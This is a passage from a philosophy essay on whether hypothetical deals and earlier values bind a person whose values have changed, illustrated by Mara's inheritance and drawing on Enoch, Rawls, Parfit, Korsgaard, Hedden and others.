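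Dworkin would object that your wish to stay alive is the whole justification here. As Enoch sets out the argument, the stranger may hold you back because you would have consented, and you would have consented for certain reasons, so those reasons make his act permissible and the consent contributes nothing. Enoch rejects only the last step. A substance dissolves in water because of its physical structure, but a biologist can still rightly explain an effect by the substance's solubility if several different structures would have made it soluble and produced the same effect. Similarly, you might have turned back out of fear or for your family's sake, but the stranger needs to know only that you would have turned back.

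Enoch explains why this should matter by asking what real consent is for. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because only real water quenches thirst. Consent protects autonomy, and Enoch separates two concerns that go by that name. One is *sovereignty*, having the final say. If he asks for the salt and his daughter won't pass it because she is worried about his health, she overrides him on a matter that is his to decide, even though none of his deep convictions is at stake.

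The other concern is *nonalienation*, which is living by commitments one identifies with. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. Both would refuse it if awake, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. The believer endorses her objection, while the anxious patient may wish to be rid of his. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the anxious patient but finds treating the believer more troubling, because it would be an assault on her self.

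What someone would have consented to can show whether an act fits her commitments, so it can address the concern about nonalienation. It can't address the concern about sovereignty, because she had the final say and never exercised it. Enoch thinks contracts are mostly about sovereignty, and he suggests that this is why Dworkin's dismissal of hypothetical contracts is so plausible. Enoch's view therefore gives Leo little support. If Mara were unreachable and a trustee had to decide whether to share her winnings, it would matter that sharing fitted her commitments, but the trustee would be sharing out of respect for Mara rather than to pay a debt to Leo.

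### Commitments then or commitments now

Dworkin himself allows that hypothetical consent matters in medicine. A doctor gives a transfusion to an unconscious man who would have agreed to it. The man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin defends the doctor because the man's will favoured the transfusion at the time. Enoch's account supports the same answer, since the treatment fitted the commitments the man then had.

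This case is easy because the doctor both decided and acted before the conversion. Mara would have made the deal while she loved wilderness, but she spends the money when she cares only about medicine. Enoch does not discuss which commitments count in such a case, though his reasons mostly favour the present ones. Spending the money on wilderness now would mean acting on a commitment Mara no longer identifies with or even has, whereas the anxious patient still has his fear. But Enoch also describes autonomy as authorship of one's own life story, and a story includes its earlier chapters. Someone who had given twenty years to wilderness might think that authorship extends to how that work ends, but the metaphor is too loose to settle the matter.

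Enoch credits Sarah Moss with a harder case. An unconscious Christian Scientist's faith forbids a transfusion, but if he had been awake, he would for some reason have lost his faith and accepted the transfusion. Enoch is unsure about this case, but suggests that the imagined situation may only mask the man's commitment, much as packing a glass in foam stops it from breaking without making it less fragile. If so, the commitments that count are the ones a person actually has, not the ones he would acquire in the imagined situation.

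The new-values reading is awkward here because it imagines that Mara cared about medicine before the toss, when she did not. If her present commitments count because they are hers now, she can ask directly whether sharing with Leo fits them, without imagining a deal.

### A contract for people who may change their minds

Rawls avoids choosing between earlier and later aims by keeping both out of the contract. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), the parties in the original position represent citizens whose particular aims they do not know. They do know that each citizen has two "highest-order interests", one in exercising a sense of justice and one in being able to form, revise and pursue her own view of what makes a life worthwhile.

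The parties therefore have to bargain for what Rawls calls primary goods rather than for wilderness or medicine. People need these goods whatever their aims are. They are basic liberties, free choice of occupation, the powers that go with offices, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Some are on the list partly because people change their minds. Liberty of conscience lets a person reconsider her beliefs, and free choice of occupation lets her act on what she concludes. Any agreement by a citizen to give up the basic liberties is void from the start, so a believer could not legally bind herself never to leave her church.

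A citizen who changes her aims keeps her standing. Rawls mentions Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus. We might call such a convert a different person, but as a citizen he keeps the same rights, duties and property, apart from any claims that depended on his old religion. Wanting something badly doesn't entitle a citizen to more either. Rawls imagines one person satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The second gets no extra income, because Rawls holds citizens responsible for adjusting their tastes to what they can fairly expect. Similarly, strong objections to another faith don't entitle believers to restrict it.

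Rawls designed this contract for the main institutions of a society, not for a private inheritance. But if Mara and Leo had bargained without knowing their causes, they could not have named wilderness or music. The obvious agreement would have been to divide the money and let each spend half as they pleased. Leo's cause would get 50, and Mara could give her 50 to medicine. Leo would keep his share even if she came to need the whole 100 for a hospital ward, or came to hate music. The earlier Mara would lose, because Rawls's parties protect her freedom to revise her aims but not the aims she gives up, so none of the money would have to go to wilderness.

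This does not make the hypothetical contract binding, as Rawls himself later said. He described the original position as a device for working out what we already think is fair. For example, the parties do not know their social position because we do not think being rich is a good reason to favour principles that benefit the rich. On this account, the contract's force comes from the fairness of the conditions, which is the kind of independent reason Dworkin had asked for. Dworkin did not object to hypothetical reasoning as such. Clayton (2015) observes in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that both men used it in their theories of justice.

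### Ranking lives from above

Someone who dislikes leaving both sets of aims out of the deal could try to rank them instead. Is it better to be a lover of wilderness with 50 to spend on forests, or a lover of medicine with 50 to spend on hospitals? A preference between alternatives like these, which include a person's own aims and tastes, is an *extended preference*. The economist John Harsanyi pioneered the idea in the 1950s as a way of comparing how well off different people are, and he held that everyone ultimately has the same extended preferences. Serge-Christophe Kolm, another economist, argued that if two people's preferences differ, something about the people must explain it. Once we include that something in the description of the options, their preferences will agree. In a version due to Kenneth Arrow, one function gives everyone's well-being:

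w = u(x, y),

where x stands for a person's circumstances, such as her wealth and rights, and y for her personal features, including her abilities, desires and final ends. If everyone accepted the same u, we could use it to judge Mara's possible deals without siding with either her earlier or her later self.

Rawls objects that people who accepted such a ranking would treat their own aims as one more thing to adjust. If lovers of medicine ranked above lovers of wilderness who had the same money, the earlier Mara would have had reason to give up wilderness, and the later Mara would have to give up medicine as soon as something else ranked higher. Rawls calls such people "bare persons". They are ready to abandon any conviction or loyalty for a life with greater overall satisfaction, so they have no view of the good of their own. Pettigrew makes a similar complaint about the case of Aneri, who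 would have to join the police for a tiny gain in satisfaction.

Rawls also doubts that a common ranking exists. He imagines a society in which one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, another enjoys risk and rivalry, and each finds the other's way of life distasteful. He sees no common basis for comparing their lives. Arrow himself was uneasy about the idea, and wrote that reducing an individual to a list of qualities denies her individuality.

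The best defence of extended preferences is in Greaves and Lederman (2016), *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. They argue that these are simply preferences. John may prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, even though he can't become either, just as a sick person may prefer to be well when there is no cure. He does not have to imagine forgetting who he is to have this preference. They represent each alternative as a pair of a possible world and an individual in it. In the preferences we ordinarily talk about, the individual is always oneself.

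This model allows people to rank the pairs differently, and Greaves and Lederman reject Harsanyi's claim that everyone ranks them the same way. John Broome states the objection to arguments like Kolm's in the title of his paper, *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*. Growing up near a forest may cause someone to love forests without being one of the things she has preferences about. If extended preferences can differ, Rawls's objection is much weaker, because it targeted a single ranking that everyone shares. The earlier Mara may well rank being a lover of wilderness with 50 above being a lover of medicine with 100, because she is devoted to wilderness.

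But the later Mara will probably rank those two lives in the opposite order, so we again have to decide whose ranking to use or find a way to combine them. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining different people's extended preferences runs into a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They recommend dropping the condition that the combined ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

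Even so, Greaves and Lederman do not think extended preferences are a promising basis for comparing well-being. They argue that any such theory must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave many comparisons unsettled, or accept some very odd commitments. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome argues that a theory that takes all its information about well-being from preferences cannot compare different people at all. Adler is more hopeful in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), but as Greaves and Lederman read him, he treats a preference between two people's lives as a judgement about which of them is better off. To use his approach, Mara would already need a view about which of her two lives was better, which is what the ranking was supposed to provide.

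### When the "yes" comes from pressure

So far, the earlier and later values have been equally respectable. Pettigrew considers values with a worse history in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA. In one example, a host offers to give her guest an ornament he admires. She always wants other people to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. The preference is genuine, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks it still seems wrong for the guest to take the ornament, though less wrong than if he had threatened her. Pettigrew makes a similar point about a patient who accepts a very risky operation because everyone around her has always taught that only productive lives have value.

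Now suppose the guest takes the ornament without asking, reasoning that his host would have said yes. Her hypothetical "yes" can't be worth more than the real one, since the same values lie behind both. Likewise, if the earlier Mara had grown up in such a family and would have agreed to give Leo 80 of the 100, he could not reasonably claim 80 on that basis. The case also shows a gap in Enoch's account, because he identifies deep commitments largely by whether a person endorses them, and the host does endorse her generosity.

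Pressure does not always invalidate consent. Holt, another of Pettigrew's characters, never wanted children but has one because society and a partner make it so hard to refuse. While raising the child, Holt comes to see imaginative play, which once seemed dull, as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective. Holt's new values came from paying attention to parenthood, which left Holt free to make up their own mind. People are much less free to do that when they fear punishment or have never encountered another way of thinking.

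On this view, it matters how each set of values formed, not which came first. If Mara came to care about medicine while nursing her dying father, her new values look sound, but a devotion that a cult frightened her into would not. Sound and unsound origins will often be hard to tell apart, since Holt's partner and society also forced Holt to pay attention. But a person who asks what she would have agreed to should also ask where the values behind her answer came from.

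### What Leo can still claim

If Leo's claim rests on fairness, it may survive Mara's change of values. He had as good a claim to the inheritance as she did, and he would have shared it if he had won. Both facts remain true whether she loves forests or hospitals, and even if she now detests music. But Mara may deny that fairness ever required more than an honest coin toss. If she is right, Leo had no claim to a share even while she loved wilderness.

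If the claim rests on Mara's own commitments, it may not hold once her values change. Her shift from caring about forests to caring about hospitals need not affect it, since she may still believe in sharing with someone who ran the same risk. But if she has also stopped caring about being fair to Leo, sharing no longer fits anything she is committed to. Leo could then appeal only to commitments she used to have, and he would need to explain why those should still bind her.

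## Whether the earlier party is still the same person

Leo could point out that the old commitments were Mara's own, and that people do not normally escape their commitments by changing their minds. This reply works only if Mara is still the same person as the woman who loved wilderness, in the sense that matters for commitments. Some philosophers think that a deep enough change of values can make someone less fully the same person. If so, the earlier Mara's commitments might bind the later Mara hardly more than a neighbour's would. But the same idea could also support the earlier Mara's side, since a separate person may have claims that nobody else can cancel.

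### The nineteenth-century Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he himself asks her to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to regard the man making the request as only his later self. She promises. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

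Parfit thinks she might well consider herself still bound. She may feel she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man she loved and married. Her husband cannot excuse that betrayal, because he is not the one she would be betraying. Parfit adds that if she asks herself whether she loves her husband, the question may baffle her until she realises that she loves his earlier self.

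Parfit sets aside impaired judgement, a more ordinary reason for holding people to their earlier wishes. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian, however, is calm and of sound mind. His wife also accepts the usual rule that someone who has received a promise can always waive it when he is thinking clearly. She can therefore believe that her husband cannot release her only if she believes that he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to.

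### Identity by degrees

Her belief is easier to understand on Parfit's theory of personal identity, called *reductionism*. Parfit thinks a person's identity over time just consists in a continuing body and in psychological connections. These include the connection between an experience and a later memory of it, the connection between an intention and the act that carries it out, and lasting character traits. He denies that there is a further fact, beyond all the facts about bodies and minds, about whether a future person is the same person as someone alive now. Most people assume that there is such a fact and that the answer must be yes or no. Parfit compares people to nations. Once we know how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and its political system, there is nothing left to discover about whether the same nation survived.

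These connections can be many or few, strong or weak. Parfit calls this *connectedness*, and it usually weakens over the years. He distinguishes it from *continuity*, which needs only an overlapping chain of connections and either holds or fails. In an example from Thomas Reid, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, a general of eighty remembers capturing an enemy standard at forty. At forty he remembered stealing apples when he was ten, but he has since forgotten the theft. No memory connects the general directly to the boy, but a chain of memories connects them through the man of forty.

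When psychological connections have become weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. On his view, a convict is still the same person who committed the crime decades ago, and speaking of two selves doesn't imply that a new kind of thing has come into existence. Parfit also warns that "it was only my past self" can mean either that the connections are weak or that the speaker is therefore no longer responsible. Claiming to be no longer responsible requires a further argument beyond pointing out that the connections are weak.

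By this measure, Mara has changed less than it first appears. She no longer loves wilderness, but she presumably has the same memories, friends and temperament, and she still wants the inheritance to do some good. Parfit's theory would give her an excuse only if her conversion to medicine had also changed much of the rest of her character.

### Why a commitment might weaken

Parfit gets from weak connections to weak commitments by assuming that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. He compares this to family ties. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) notes that the birds outside his window are his relatives, since all animals share ancestors, but it hardly follows that they should inherit as much as his children. He thinks "They are all equally relatives" is true but too superficial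 to settle how much each should inherit, and that "all of my life is equally mine" is superficial in the same way.

If this is right, someone only weakly connected to the self who made a promise may be less bound by it, or not bound at all. Parfit claims only that this view of promises is more plausible if reductionism is true. He admits that nobody has to accept it, since a person who thinks children inherit their parents' commitments can also think that later selves inherit those of earlier selves.

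A promise can more easily allow for changes in the person who receives it than in the person who makes it. You can promise to help someone and all their later selves, just as you can promise one friend to help another. But Parfit thinks you cannot so clearly promise that all your own later selves will help, because people can bind only themselves. An actual contract between Mara and Leo could therefore have protected Leo's claim if Leo changed, but less easily if Mara changed.

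The assumption about degrees is plausible for kinship but not for everything. Mental competence also comes in degrees and matters morally, yet a contract binds a signatory of modest intelligence as fully as a brilliant one, because differences above a certain threshold don't count. Responsibility for promises could work the same way, so that anyone with enough connection to the person who promised is fully bound. Parfit's assumption makes a sliding scale possible, but he gives no reason to prefer one to a threshold.

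### Trouble with the two selves

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's principle to argue that if one self cannot bind another, the young Russian had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. If the husband is too distinct from the young man to release his wife from her promise, he is also too distinct for the young man to dispose of his property. Parfit could answer that the wife must keep her word even if the document was unfair, but it is not obvious that she ought to keep a promise to help one man give away another's land.

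Beck also points out that the wife will have changed. If twenty years have passed, her connections to the woman who promised have weakened, and on Parfit's view so has her obligation. Her husband still has many of his old memories and traits, so he should keep some of his authority to release her. Beck sees no way of telling whether her remaining obligation and his remaining authority cancel out. He even argues that if the husband's change of ideals amounts to a death, it has ended the marriage, so the woman is a widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

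These puzzles make the theory look unworkable. Palmer's *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment* gives an example in which it also looks unjust. A rich investor finds a failing artist about to jump off a bridge. He offers to make the artist's career, and in return asks only that the artist promise to help him if he ever needs it. Years later the artist is famous and the investor is ruined and living on the streets. Both men have changed greatly since they met, so on Parfit's view the artist could plausibly say that the promise no longer holds, which most people would find repugnant.

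Palmer's reason is that we ask for promises largely to make sure people will still help us after they have changed. The artist was already willing to help when he promised, so if his promise were only as strong as his resemblance to that grateful young man, the investor would have gained very little by asking for it. Palmer finds reductionism mostly convincing as an account of what people are, but concludes that commitments have to apply to whole persons. Parfit partly anticipated this reply. He thought the principle that we must keep our commitments might survive reductionism better than the principle that criminals deserve punishment, because keeping commitments is a human convention.

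Palmer's defence of promises helps Leo less than it helps the investor. The practice of promising has to survive changes of heart because people rely on it, but nobody relied on the deal that Mara and Leo never made. The hitchhiker's driver relied on his prediction that the hitchhiker would pay, so a hitchhiker who lost his old values on the way into the city would have more to answer for than Mara does.

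### How much the ideals are doing

Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, agrees that the Russian's wife may have some obligation to refuse, but he doubts that it has anything to do with the loss of her husband's earlier self. He imagines the politics reversed. The couple start out as arch-conservatives, and the husband makes his wife promise never to sign away land to the peasants, even if liberal ideas corrupt him. Years later both have become liberals and want to give land away. Adams thinks she is free to sign once her husband has made his new wishes clear. This husband has changed as much as Parfit's Russian did, so she would still be bound if the loss of an earlier self made release impossible.

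Parfit might reply that the conservative promise was void because it was a bad one, or that the wife has changed too much for it to bind her. Adams therefore adds a version in which she made the same promise to her late father-in-law, a generous man who left them the land. He thinks she would feel a real obligation in this case, though the good of the peasants might outweigh it. The promise is just as bad and she has changed just as much, so neither reply can explain why she is free in the first case but not the second.

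The comparison is imperfect, because the father-in-law gave them the land, and people often feel they should respect a donor's wishes. But Adams's diagnosis of the original case is persuasive. Readers sympathise with the young socialist's ideals, and so does his wife. She holds back from signing because it would be false to something that has given meaning to both their lives. If that is her reason, it depends on what she still values, and it would disappear if she lost the ideals too.

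The wife's feeling that her husband went when his ideals went is a common kind of reaction. *The Essential Moral Self* (2014) describes five experiments in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants how far someone would remain the same person after a change to one part of the mind, for instance through a partial brain transplant or a drug. Changes in moral traits mattered most. Memories came next, particularly emotional and autobiographical ones, while losses of perception mattered about as little as changes to the body. A year later, the same researchers surveyed 248 relatives of people with neurodegenerative diseases. Moral decline did the most to make a patient seem like someone else, and memory loss made no measurable difference.

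Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that the direction of the change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. He adapted the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod shot through his skull. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel, and others about a cruel man who became kind. They were more likely to say he was no longer the same man when he had changed for the worse. Adams's reversed case fits this pattern, since few readers would regret the loss of the conservative landowner who learned to share. But if "he is not the same man" partly expresses a preference for the old values, it isn't an independent reason to honour them. Mara's move from wilderness to medicine is neither clearly an improvement nor clearly a decline, so we can learn little about her case from these reactions.

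It is also unclear what the participants meant. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that people can call someone "a different person" when they mean only that he is very unlike his old self. A woman who says her husband is not the man she married still considers herself married to him and expects him to pay his share of the mortgage. The experiments are good evidence about when people feel estranged from someone, and they help explain why the Russian's wife feels disloyal, but they don't show that her husband has lost the power to release her. Even if most people said he had, we would still need to know whether they had a good reason.

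### Changing your mind and being changed

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She thinks people still have to regard themselves as continuing agents, for practical reasons. People each have only one body to act with, so they must somehow settle the conflicts among their desires. Most of what they care about, such as a career or a friendship, also takes years. Parfit compares a person to a nation, but Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting ways of making decisions and planning together. A state is no more a deep metaphysical entity than a nation is, but people need to treat it as a single agent.

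The comparison with a state supports Mara's freedom to revise her own aims more clearly than it supports Leo's claim. A state can repeal its own laws by the proper procedure, but it cannot cancel what it owes to other states in the same way. Mara's devotion to wilderness resembles a domestic law. A contract with Leo would have resembled a treaty, but they never made one.

Korsgaard also thinks it matters how a change comes about. Someone who changes herself can become very different and still be the same person, but if a surgeon alters her character without her involvement, the change breaks the kind of continuity that matters to her as an agent. This makes the young Russian look less admirable. He talks about losing his ideals as if it were an illness he might catch, and he recruits his wife to guard against it. But if he gives up socialism after careful thought, that decision will be as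 much his own as the decision to sign the document, and he is now refusing to consider reasons he has not yet heard.

His precaution is easier to defend if he expects comfort and flattery to weaken his ideals without his thinking them through. In practice it may be hard to tell this kind of change from one that comes through reflection, and Korsgaard leaves open what to say about people who change drastically after a tragedy. If Mara came to care about medicine while nursing her dying father, she may have chosen what to make of an experience she did not choose. Korsgaard's argument gives Mara a reason to have a coherent plan for her life but leaves her free to decide which aims to pursue, since a plan built around hospitals can be as coherent as one built around forests.

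### Who can release her

If the Russian's wife made her promise to someone who no longer exists, perhaps nobody can release her. Parfit compares her to someone who promised a dying friend that she would help his children. Once the friend has died, he cannot waive the promise, and the children's guardian cannot waive it for him. But if her husband is still the same person, he can release her in the ordinary way.

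Suppose the earlier Mara had solemnly promised herself that the inheritance would go to wilderness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives Marcus Singer's argument that such a promise could not bind her. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you, and whoever has a right can give it up. You could therefore cancel a duty to yourself whenever you liked, but Singer thinks nobody can release himself from a real obligation. Hobbes had made the same point about rulers and their own laws: "he is free, that can be free when he will".

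Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, replies that self-release is possible. A lender can forgive a debt at any moment, but the borrower owes the money until she does. On this view, Mara is bound by her promise to herself until she releases herself from it. Paul Schofield objects that a duty you can drop at will does not constrain you. Yulia Kanygina's work suggests in answer that a valid release takes more than a whim. In one of her examples, a diabetic who craves cake tells herself that a slice or two can do no harm. She knows the risks and is being weak, so she has not released herself from her duty to look after her health. By this standard, Mara can release herself from the old promise after thinking hard about her new values, but not on a passing impulse in a car showroom.

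Schofield avoids the paradox differently. He argues that a person can make demands on herself from different points in her life, and cannot waive a demand that belongs to a point she does not now occupy. He uses this to defend the older Russian. On his view, the young socialist owes it to his later self not to restrict that self's choices, and cannot waive this demand on the later self's behalf. Critics reply that this is too strict, because it seems to forbid taking a medicine that cures a serious illness now but causes moderate side effects later.

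One could try to reverse Schofield's argument and say that the later Mara cannot waive what her earlier self would have demanded. But the older Russian will be there to resent the document, whereas the earlier Mara will never learn what happened to the money. *What We Owe Past Selves* (Munch 2023) gives some reason to think this difference need not be decisive. Many people believe we should respect the privacy of the dead, who will never find out either, and Munch argues from this that we sometimes ought to respect the privacy of our own past selves. A woman might hesitate to read her teenage diary aloud at a party. Still, leaving a diary closed is much less demanding than spending 50 on a cause she no longer cares about.

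*Duties to the unified self* (Leuenberger, 2025) opposes dividing a person into parts that owe things to one another, because a person has interests that go beyond those of any part. For instance, Mara may want her life to make sense as a whole, an interest that neither the part of her that loves forests nor the part that loves hospitals has on its own.

The earlier Mara's claim to her own half of the money therefore faces a dilemma if it rests on a promise. If she and the later Mara are separate parties, she could not bind the later Mara, who, unlike the Russian's wife, never promised her anything. If they are the same person, the later Mara can release herself after proper thought. The earlier Mara would need a claim that does not depend on a promise, such as the kind of respect people think they owe the dead.

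### Obligations without identity, and identity without obligations

Leo's position is different, because obligations can outlast the person who incurred them. When a woman dies in debt, her executor pays her creditors from her estate before her children receive anything, even though the children never borrowed the money. If fairness gave Leo a claim to half of the inheritance, that claim could likewise attach to the money, whoever now controls it.

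Insisting that she is a different person wouldn't help the later Mara either. She is entitled to the 100 only because the earlier Mara had a claim to the inheritance and won a coin toss. If she is someone else, she never entered the toss, and she needs to explain why she should have the winnings. She can't disown her earlier self's obligations and keep everything her earlier self won. The middle-aged Russian has the same problem if he says he is not the man who signed the document but still expects to inherit the estates.

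Adams similarly points out that hardly anyone thinks a nation has a deep identity beyond its people and institutions, but most of us think nations can be guilty of wrongs and can receive compensation for wrongs they suffer. So even if Parfit is right that personal identity is shallow, people might still have obligations that last for decades.

Being the same person also doesn't show that someone should keep serving his old values. A man who at twenty wanted above all to see his country's monarchy restored might at fifty think monarchy is absurd. He remembers every meeting and has the same friends and temper, so nobody doubts that he is the same man. If he borrowed money from a fellow royalist, he should pay it back, but his old wish for a king doesn't obviously give him any reason to donate to the cause. It gives him none according to time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational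 now depends only on present beliefs and values.

Adams describes how the past could still matter to him. Many people treat their whole lives as projects. They take out thirty-year mortgages, start books that will take twenty years to finish, and care whether their lives are morally coherent. If Mara sees her life this way, she might not want her twenty years of work for the forests to be wasted, and might therefore send them some of the money. Adams argues that caring about one's life as a whole is reasonable, but not that living differently would be irrational. If the later Mara does not care how her earlier work turns out, the fact that it was hers gives her little reason to pay for its completion.

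## The case for judging by present values alone

Some philosophers think the later Mara needs no excuse for ignoring what she used to care about. On their view, whether a person acts rationally depends only on what she believes and values at the time. Her earlier self may be a useful source of information, like a well-informed friend, but has no more authority over her than a friend does.

### Time-slice rationality

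Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends two principles about time-slices, where a time-slice is a person at a single moment. According to *Synchronicity*, the attitudes you ought to have now do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. According to *Impartiality*, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's. The past can still affect what attitudes you ought to have now through your memories, since these are part of your present state of mind.

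Hedden's main argument uses a science-fiction case. A woman in New York enters a machine that scans her body, destroys it, and makes one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, both or neither. But we can work out what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe without settling that question, because the answer depends only on the evidence that copy has. Hedden also argues that being rational means making sense from your own perspective, and that your perspective consists of your present mental state.

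Both arguments are about belief, and the first is less convincing for deals. If the woman had borrowed money before she entered the machine, we might need to know whether the copy is the same person before deciding whether the copy should repay it. But that is a question about what the copy owes. Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* defends a general view of rationality, and someone can be rational and still wrong another person. So Leo might have a claim on Mara even if Hedden is right.

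Hedden doesn't let people's present values settle everything, either. Lenman (2017) explains in *Reasons without Humans* that Hedden rejects the rule that a person's ultimate preferences must stay the same, so Mara's change of heart is not irrational in itself. But Hedden also holds that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational. If so, the earlier and later Mara cannot both be right, and the later one might be mistaken. Hedden argues that people can plausibly know the basic moral truths by reflection alone, and that an ideally rational agent would be certain of all truths that can be known this way. Lenman calls this argument "breathtakingly quick and dirty". Mara can accept Synchronicity without it, because she needs only the simpler view that her actual present values determine what it is rational for her to do.

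The simpler view is very tolerant of people who keep changing their minds. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses a student who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. She will never finish a degree, but on any given day her plans fit her wishes. The reviewer suggests that Hedden could accept this result and say that she is indecisive but still rational.

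*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) explains why such behaviour might look irrational even if it isn't. Suppose a game show offers you two boxes, one containing a beach holiday and the other a ski trip. You can add a 50-dollar voucher to either box and then take one home. You put the voucher in with the beach holiday, immediately decide you would rather ski, and take the other box. This looks foolish, although each choice suited your preferences when you made it. Doody explains this by saying that people want to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves, and you could have hidden your change of mind by taking the beach holiday. Similarly, Mara may be reluctant to stop funding forests because stopping would make her look fickle. If so, she has a reason to continue, but it comes from something she wants now.

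### From changed evidence to changed values

DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against dynamic consistency, the requirement that a person's choices at different times fit together. The argument assumes that you now and you later are different decision-makers. You have different evidence at the two times, and neither set of evidence is privileged for judging both choices. Schwarz writes in *Aggregating utility across time* that a similar view is the most popular one in the theory of sequential choice, namely that an agent should treat her future self as she would treat a different agent.

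The next premise is that intentions do not bind your later self. DiGiovanni argues that intending her to pay the driver no more obliges her to do it than your endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Sometimes you can really bind her, and then you should. Ordinary resolutions also tend to work, either because nothing relevant changes before you act or because you come to want to follow through. For example, if you promise to keep a friend's secret, your conscience will probably make you want to keep it.

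The last premise concerns blame. Suppose your choices together lead to a worse result, by standards you hold throughout, than another series of choices would have. DiGiovanni argues that two agents, your earlier and later selves, produced this loss and neither fully controlled it. The later self was choosing only her own act, and it may have been the best one available to her.

This leads to an answer to Carlsmith, who asked why the hitchhiker shouldn't pay, given that he would gladly have strapped on a bomb to force himself to. DiGiovanni imagines that your mother, who cares about your life as much as you do, meets you and the driver when you arrive. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn five dollars. She is delighted that you are alive, but burning the money would do nothing to help you. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city is in the same position. But in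 the original case, the driver decides whether to rescue the hitchhiker by predicting whether he will pay. The comparison leaves out this important feature, because the driver's decision to rescue you didn't depend on a prediction about your mother. If it had, it would be less obvious that she should refuse.

In DiGiovanni's case, the earlier and later selves share their values, so a critic can object that the later self wanted the rescue too. DiGiovanni has to answer that the later self can no longer do anything to bring it about. If her values have changed, the critic may not be able to make the objection. In the version of Omega's game where the 10,000 dollars would have gone to a church the woman has since left, she doesn't wish that payment had been made when the coin lands tails. A change in values also makes it harder to describe her inconsistency as a loss. When Mara gives to hospitals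 after years of giving to forests, her earlier self would see a waste and her later self sees an improvement, and they share no standard by which both would call it a mistake.

Two selves with opposed values can still both do badly by their own standards. Lenman describes Hedden's variation on Parfit's Russian, in which the man gives generously to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age, so the gifts cancel out. Suppose each gift is worth 10 to the self who supports the cause and −10 to the other, and that losing the money for each gift is worth −2 to both selves.

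| | Old man gives nothing | Old man gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Young man gives nothing** | young 0, old 0 | young −12, old 8 |
| **Young man gives** | young 8, old −12 | young −4, old −4 |

Each self does better by giving, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither gave. This is a prisoner's dilemma within one life. Hedden responds that rationality applies to single decisions and not to sequences of them, so both selves may have decided rationally. That is a reasonable response about blame, but both selves would still be better off with a truce, which several philosophers think a rational person could keep.

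### Plans and resolve

Their test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You would be paid before the time came to drink, so drinking would gain you nothing. Since you can foresee this, you will struggle to form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen conclude that it can be rational to drink. They think a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves her concerns best overall, even when it requires an act that doesn't itself serve them best.

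Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, does not require people to stick to every useful plan. On MacIntosh's (2022) account of the theory, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will leave your life worse than if you had never formed the intention. Someone who drinks the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A hitchhiker who pays for his rescue passes too. But Mara would fail it by sharing, even if she still loved wilderness. Now that she has won, sharing as planned would leave 50 for her cause, which would have had 100 if she had never formed the plan.

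If the later self has rejected the plan's aim, applying Gauthier's test also requires deciding whether the old or the new values define "worse". A hitchhiker whose values have changed on the way may still be glad, by his new values, to be alive, in which case he should pay. The later Mara, who now cares about medicine instead of forests, has no reason to carry out a plan to fund forests. The theory recommends resolve because it serves the agent's concerns, which counts against judging her by values she no longer holds.

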